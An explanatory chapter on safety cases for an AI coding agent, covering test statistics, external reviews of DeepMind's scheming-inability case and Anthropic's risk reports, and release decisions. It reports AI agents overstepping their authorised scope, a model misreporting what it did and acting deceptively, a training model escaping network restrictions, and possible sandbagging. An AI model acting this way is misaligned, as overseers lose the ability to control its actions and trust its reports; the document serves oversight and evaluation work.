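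Logs also have gaps, because last year's tickets record the work engineers gave each other, and they may give the agent different work. Once the agent is in use, people will also interrupt it and answer its questions. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In a passage that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares this estimate with data from Claude Code, its coding agent, where 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures aren't directly comparable, because its own measures how long the model runs. But METR tested the model without interruptions, while Anthropic observed it pausing for feedback. A check without interruptions gives little evidence of how an agent behaves when an engineer changes the task halfway through.

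Logs also go out of date. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, measured at list prices, rose by 62 percent between September and October. Tickets sampled before such a change may not be representative of the work that follows, so the company should repeat the sorting at regular intervals.

### Exploratory testing and the Good–Turing estimate

In exploratory testing, people or other agents try whatever they like within the setting the claim covers. They might give the agent contradictory tickets, close a ticket while the agent is working on it, or ask the agent to finish something a colleague abandoned. The company records every violation and sorts them by kind. If a new kind appears, the company adds a row to the coverage table and writes a fixed check for it.

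At some point the testers have to stop, and the company will want to know how much they have missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in $n$ runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about

$$\frac{N_1}{n}$$

Suppose 4 kinds of violation appear exactly once in 1,000 exploratory runs (invented figures). The estimate is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4 percent.

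We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 1,000 runs in turn. A run contains a kind of violation missing from the other 999 only if it has one of the 4 kinds seen once. Assuming no run has two of those kinds, 4 runs in 1,000 would have shown a new kind, and the next run should have about the same chance of doing so if it is drawn in the same way. Kinds that appeared many times don't affect the estimate, because setting aside one example leaves others.

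The estimate is rough because 4 is a small count, and chance variation would allow anything from about 0.1 to 1 percent. A count of zero would not prove that the testers had found everything. If 1,000 runs contained no violations, the formula would give zero, but the clean-run bound would still allow a rate of up to 0.3 percent.

It also holds only while conditions stay the same. Good testers change their approach as they learn, so their later runs differ from their earlier ones. The company can give the testers fixed instructions for the 1,000 runs that it counts, and let them improvise before and after. It must restart the count when it introduces a new model, tool or permission. It must also decide in advance how finely to sort the violations. Nearly every violation will look new if the company treats each edited file as a separate kind, but only the first will if it puts them all under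 "overstepping".

The 0.4 percent doesn't refute the claim, even though it is four times the tolerated rate, because the testers were looking for violations and their runs are not a fair sample of tickets. The figure is better evidence about the coverage table. If testers still have a 1 in 250 chance of finding a new kind of violation on each run, another 1,000 runs would probably add a few rows, so the company should be reluctant to say that its list of facets is complete. The estimate doesn't measure how much harm the next kind would do.

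### Recording a gap in the safety case

The company can record a gap in one of three ways. If it can still gather the missing evidence, it should enter the gap as a **defeater** against the subclaim the gap undermines and leave the defeater open until the results are in. If it can keep the agent out of the untested circumstance, it can put a **limit on the claim**. If it can do neither in time, it should submit the gap as a **residual doubt**.

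| Gap (invented) | Recorded as | Entry in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated limit with an obstacle | Defeater | "No check combines these conditions, so the facets do not cover every kind of ticket. Open until a new check is complete." |
| Hours of work | Limit on the claim | "The claim covers tasks of up to one hour. The scheduler stops the agent after that." |
| Notes between copies | Limit on the claim | "Only one copy of the agent can work in the repository at a time." |
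| New memory after release | Limit on the claim | "The claim ends when the memory setting changes. The system compares the setting with the tested one every day." |
| Kinds of violation not yet seen | Residual doubt | "In 1,000 exploratory runs, 4 kinds appeared once. The chance of a new kind on the next such run is about 0.4 percent." |

METR dealt with its shortage of long tasks by limiting its claim. In May 2026 it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. Similarly, Redwood Research states that the investigators of the July incident concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and that earlier incidents in training were out of scope. Readers therefore know not to treat the report as a full account of what OpenAI's agents did.

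A written limit was enough in those cases because METR and Redwood Research were limiting what people should conclude. The coding company has to limit what an agent does, so each limit in the table comes with a mechanism to enforce it, which the company needs to test like any other safeguard.

The entry for a residual doubt should name the claim that the gap threatens, estimate the share of tickets it affects, and describe the evidence that would resolve the doubt. A general admission that testing is never complete is not enough. The entry should also name a risk owner, who has to decide whether to accept the doubt or attach a condition to the release. The company can't record the 6 violations this way, because that would make a failed check look like a missing one.

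## How reviewers assess the case and decide on release

The risk owner who has to accept or reject the residual doubts about the coding agent should not rely only on the people who wrote the safety case. Its writers want the release to go ahead, and people who have defended an argument for months find it hard to see its faults. Outside reviewers can help, and a 2026 review of a Google DeepMind safety case illustrates what they can find and what they need from the developer.

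### The review of DeepMind's safety case

DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming has two parts, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. To cause severe harm ($H$), a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans ($S$) and situational awareness ($A$), an understanding of its own circumstances. And Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these:

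$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A$$

The sign $\neg$ means "not". If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming. A critic therefore has to show that one of them is false, unsupported or too vague to judge.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. Each first read it alone and listed concerns, so that nobody simply adopted a colleague's view. Together they then examined its scope and logic, drew a model of the system, and worked out ways it could cause severe harm. Some weighed the evidence while others searched for counter-examples. Because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, the reviewers finished by writing three counter-cases to try to show that it was not safe to deploy.

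The reviewers had trouble early on with the wording of the top claim. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", and in other work DeepMind had left it to society to decide what counts. The reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether the claim covered harm from honest mistakes, or from a person misusing a model that was also scheming. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

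The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that had required no stealth. Besides the CrowdStrike outage, they found Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty code on 1 August 2012. Within 45 minutes the code sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns a model with bad aims. But DeepMind's premise depended on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the CrowdStrike outage contradicts that. If a harmful change can pass ordinary checks by accident, a deliberate one that looks just as routine might pass too. DeepMind had labelled its support for the assumption "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers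 found only a short comparison with human employees.

The reviewers also weighed DeepMind's test results, making the comparison that a likelihood ratio makes but reporting it in words. The results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably match top humans at stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked that level of stealth in deployment. The situational awareness results followed the same pattern.

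The two people who did this work found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the output was not directly useful. They recommend it only if time permits. This makes sense, because the main dispute was whether the test tasks resembled deployment, which a ratio can't settle. The coding agent's reviewers should likewise compare the test tickets with real ones before they spend days on the arithmetic.

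According to one counter-case, behavioural tests alone cannot justify a very high-stakes deployment of a model whose workings nobody can inspect. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, and its stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less separate evidence than their number suggested. The other objections are that DeepMind's case relies on human oversight, which a fast and prolific system can overwhelm, and that it lacks evidence about how the organisation works. All these objections also apply to the coding agent. They matter less if a colleague can revert the agent's worst edit, so the company should establish how bad the worst outcome could be before deciding how much evidence is enough.

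The reviewers lost a lot of time because their access was limited. DeepMind staff clarified the top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end, but they had little other contact with the reviewers. The reviewers had no description of the system and its surroundings, no hazard analysis and no safety requirements, and they didn't know whether such documents existed, so they had to construct their own versions. They also couldn't assess the remaining risk or the confidence the case deserved, because DeepMind had identified defeaters without estimating the risk they posed or explaining why it was acceptable. With closer contact, the reviewers might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

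The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing the case and its tests, and they consider the faults typical of the field.

### METR's reviews and the value of access

METR has had much better access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for its first review, published in October 2025. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March. It promised to update its review if the public version contained changes that materially affected its opinions. The coding agent's reviewers should also state which version they assessed, because otherwise the company could edit the case and keep the endorsement.

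Reviewers with good access may still find a developer's argument inadequate. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the results were little evidence of the overall risk because of problems including the sample size, the framing and the granularity of the questions. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

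Much of the evidence behind that section was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists internal test suites, internal monitoring and the survey, which the public report only summarises. Outsiders therefore had to rely on METR to judge whether the summaries were fair, and METR had seen only some of the underlying material.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge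 publicly without revealing what they cover. The terms are stricter for SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

Six people may be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who compares them with the large, rotating teams that examine big banks. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. The objection is fair, because DeepMind's six part-time reviewers needed three months to complete one round of review on a single published case. A small team can still do useful work if it chooses a few important claims and reports which ones it did not review.

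thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November 2026. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it in internal use, and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised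 in September.

Reviewers also need time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than agreed. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be.

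The companies also choose their evaluators and often have other ties to them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it discloses that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Robin Bloomfield, who helped to develop Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The coding company can't avoid this problem entirely, but it can pay reviewers the same whatever they conclude. It can also agree in writing, before the review starts, how long they will have, what they can see and what they can publish.

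### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Even an excellent review achieves little if the person who approves the release does not understand it. In the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave used the term "paper safety" for documents that nobody uses to find danger. AI could make this problem worse. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-generated documents may look coherent although no person understands them, and that decision-makers have less and less time to read them.

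Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers write a *personal understanding statement*, a small safety case about their own understanding. Its top claim is that the person understands enough to make this decision. Four subclaims cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how it was framed. For each, the person must show they can explain it, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

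For the coding agent, a reviewer might ask the manager questions like these (invented):

- **Explain.** Why don't 940 clean runs show that the agent is within the tolerated rate?
- **Predict.** If the grader misses half of all violations, what happens to the 1.0 percent bound?
- **Challenge.** Which result would persuade you to hold the release?
- **Revise.** Engineers can now leave the folder field blank. Which part of the case fails?

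A manager who knows that the bound doubles to 2 percent knows something that a slide with five green ticks doesn't show. But managers could rehearse the answers, and one who understands the risk may still approve the release to meet a deadline. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on decision-makers, so nobody knows how well the tests work.

Reviewers can also look for paper safety by asking what the safety case has changed. If the company withheld a permission, repaired a scenario or narrowed its claim because of the case, someone was using it. The case was probably just paperwork if it grew to 200 pages while the agent, the controls and the release date stayed the same. DeepMind's reviewers similarly argue that a safety case helps people understand risks only in a culture that treats it as a tool for doing so, rather than as a compliance document.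 Haddon-Cave's criticism is therefore a good reason to check how a company uses its case, but not to go back to releasing agents without a written argument.

### Is auditing premature?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, thinks outside auditors have a valuable role. But in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she raises a more basic worry that people are talking about verifying safety claims before companies have made claims precise enough to verify. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

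Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence before anyone concentrates on auditing. She thinks investigators should form hypotheses, look for inventive ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent. She admits this openness has limits. For example, METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out the prompts its investigators used.

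Evaluators have similar doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said people had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that multi-agent systems add many more sources of variation. Evaluation is harder still when an AI can tell it is being tested.

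Others defend the evaluations. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, considers the evaluation results among the best available evidence on the safety of AI models. Mallen himself thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

A stronger reply to Cotra is that reviewers can reject a bad argument even when nobody knows how to establish a good one. DeepMind's reviewers found undefined terms and counter-examples without a settled measure of scheming, and METR could criticise a survey without knowing the true risk from automated research. This reply supports using audits to find faults, but gives little support for using them to certify safety. If an audit found no faults in a claim about losing control of AI, that would be weak evidence for the claim, for the reasons Cotra gives.

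The objection applies less to the coding agent because the claim about it concerns files, commands and a rate, and the check on unstated limits has already produced evidence against that claim. Cotra's remedy still suits the company, which should give reviewers the scenarios, the grader's instructions, all the counts and a sample of transcripts so that they can disagree with the company's judgements. It should be more careful about making the scenarios public, because future models could learn them in training.

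### Four possible decisions

A review should lead to one of four decisions. The company can *release* the agent if the evidence supports the claim under the permissions it plans to grant, and a named risk owner has accepted each residual doubt. It can *release with narrower permissions* if the evidence supports only a smaller claim and a tested mechanism keeps the agent within those permissions. It should *retest* if new runs could fill a gap and the results could change the decision. It should *hold* the release if the evidence contradicts the claim and no restriction makes the danger tolerable, or if the reviewers cannot get the evidence they need.

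Retesting is the easiest of these to abuse. An invented agent that leaves its scope in 1 run in 200 has a 22 percent chance of passing a 300-run check without a violation. If the company repeats the check five times, the chance of at least one clean result is

$$1-(1-0.22)^5 \approx 0.71$$

The company should therefore decide in advance how many retests it will allow, and report every retest it runs. It should retest only after changing the agent or to fill a named gap, not merely to get a better result.

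OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra, confirming on 28 September that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned the release for October, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model overstepped its scope, which is the behaviour the coding company is testing for. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done.

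Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to choose between this greater persistence and more certainty that the model would not do anything unsafe or unauthorised, and it did not let the improvement make up for the failures. As thezvi notes, OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further for later releases, so the hold applies only to this version.

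The decision is encouraging because it was expensive and OpenAI announced it. But people outside OpenAI can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was or how far below it the model fell. The coding company should write its threshold into the claim and publish the result beside it.

A hold can also come before training. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company's plan to first use smaller runs to assess the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This is a good use of a hold because OpenAI named the evidence it was waiting for.

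### Who decides, and at which stage

On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines that ask companies to write a safety case before such training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

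A veto protects against a common failure in which everyone has doubts but assumes the others are satisfied. But these reviewers all work for the company, so they share its commercial pressures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not internal or external deployment.

OpenAI described those later stages on 18 November. A model starts in sealed research environments, moves to use by OpenAI's staff and may then reach customers. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move because it can rely on different protections at each stage. During research, OpenAI depends heavily on containment and monitoring, but once a model has wider access, the model's alignment and the controls built into the surrounding system matter more.

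It is less clear who makes the final decision on a release. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. The November account states only that the group and the committee "may" be involved. A reviewer would want to know which decisions these two bodies must see, because a manager in a hurry could otherwise bypass them.

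Reviewers should also ask how quickly the company can reverse a release. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a command. At the invented volume of 20,000 tasks a month, a delay of two and a half hours would let the coding agent start nearly 70 more tasks. The company releasing the agent should practise stopping it before release and give the engineer on duty the authority to do so.

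### What the coding agent's evidence supports

The reviewers can now go through the company's draft summary sentence by sentence. All the sentences and figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented figures.

| Sentence in the draft | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "In 300 runs with a stated limit, the grader recorded no violations." | Supported | It describes the record, provided the log accounts for every run |
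| "On short tickets with a stated limit, the agent oversteps on fewer than 1 in 100." | Supported only with assumptions | The runs must be independent, the tickets realistic and the grader accurate. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of one scenario, the bound is 5.3% |
| "The agent leaves its scope in at most 1 task in 1,000." | Not supported | Even the best checks allow rates ten times as high |
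| "The agent respects limits that nobody states." | Contradicted | It committed 6 violations in 300 runs |
| "The agent can work unattended for hours." | Not supported | A rate of 7.2% is still possible after 40 clean runs |
| "The agent leaves irrelevant confidential files alone." | Not supported | No check aims at this |
| "With the permission barrier, at most 1 task in 1,000 changes a file outside the named folder." | Not yet supported | The company has not tested the barrier |

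The reviewers should therefore refuse the original release. A full hold seems unnecessary because the company can restrict the agent and test the restrictions. The best decision is to retest the agent with narrower permissions and release it only if the results support the last sentence in the table.

The new configuration would combine the permission barrier with the limits already in the company's claim: named folders only, one copy at a time and at most an hour per ticket. Because the barrier covers only writes, the company would also remove confidential files from the agent's reach and cut the terminal's connection to outside networks.

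Suppose testers then attempt 3,000 different forbidden writes and the barrier blocks all of them. The rate at which such writes get through is then below 0.1 percent by the clean-run formula. The claim about changed files would hold even if the agent attempted one forbidden write on every ticket, as long as its attempts resembled the testers'. The tests would not cover someone later switching the barrier off by mistake, so the company could attempt a harmless forbidden write every morning and stop the agent if the write succeeds.

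The new argument depends on the barrier, so the company would still need to rerun its behavioural checks with the barrier in place to see whether the agent tries to get around it. These reruns would not have to establish a rate of 1 in 1,000.

If the review goes well, the reviewers could approve a claim such as *for 90 days, on tickets of up to an hour that name a folder, Release 1.0 will change a file outside that folder in at most 1 task in 1,000*. This is much narrower than "the agent stays within its authorised scope". It doesn't cover, for instance, whether the agent makes a bad change inside the folder, or whether it tries to overstep and fails. The release notice should use the narrow claim, because engineers who read the broad one may trust the agent with work that nobody has tested.

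### When the decision expires

A safety case can go out of date while people are still reviewing it. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November 2026, but it had already evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

DeepMind's reviewers found a related problem with its assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, the models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the dangerous level. Developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the safety case, because a model that understands its situation is a more useful product. The reviewers want a safety case to state how long it is valid and which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

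The coding agent's claim lasts 90 days, but some events should reopen the case sooner.

| Event (invented) | What the company does |
|---|---|
| A new model version or system prompt | Withdraws approval until it has rerun all the checks |
| A new tool, permission or memory setting | Looks for new hazards, then reruns the checks with the change in place |
| The barrier was off for a day | Stops the agent and inspects every change from that day |
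| Engineers start assigning different kinds of ticket | Sorts a new sample of tickets and updates the coverage table |
| Someone finds a fault in the grader | Grades the stored transcripts again and recalculates the bounds |
| Forbidden changes take effect more often than the claim allows | Suspends write access and reopens the whole case |

The last of these needs a numerical threshold, because a single forbidden change would not refute a claim that allows 1 in 1,000. Suppose the company grades the first 1,000 real tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the company would expect one forbidden change and would see four or more only about 2 percent of the time. It could therefore agree in advance to suspend write access at the fourth. A single forbidden change that causes serious damage should be enough to trigger the suspension.

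A rise in capability could also reopen a case. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article from the Greek outlet InfoCom, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the published values come from internal code that outsiders cannot verify, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Developers could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a limit. The coding company can use a simpler trigger that its reviewers can check, such as any change to the model's version number.

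The agent's write access should end automatically on day 90 unless the risk owner renews it. To renew it, the risk owner would need the results from real tasks, a list of everything that has changed and a new decision from the reviewers. If access continued by default, a busy team could postpone the next review for months while the agent kept working.
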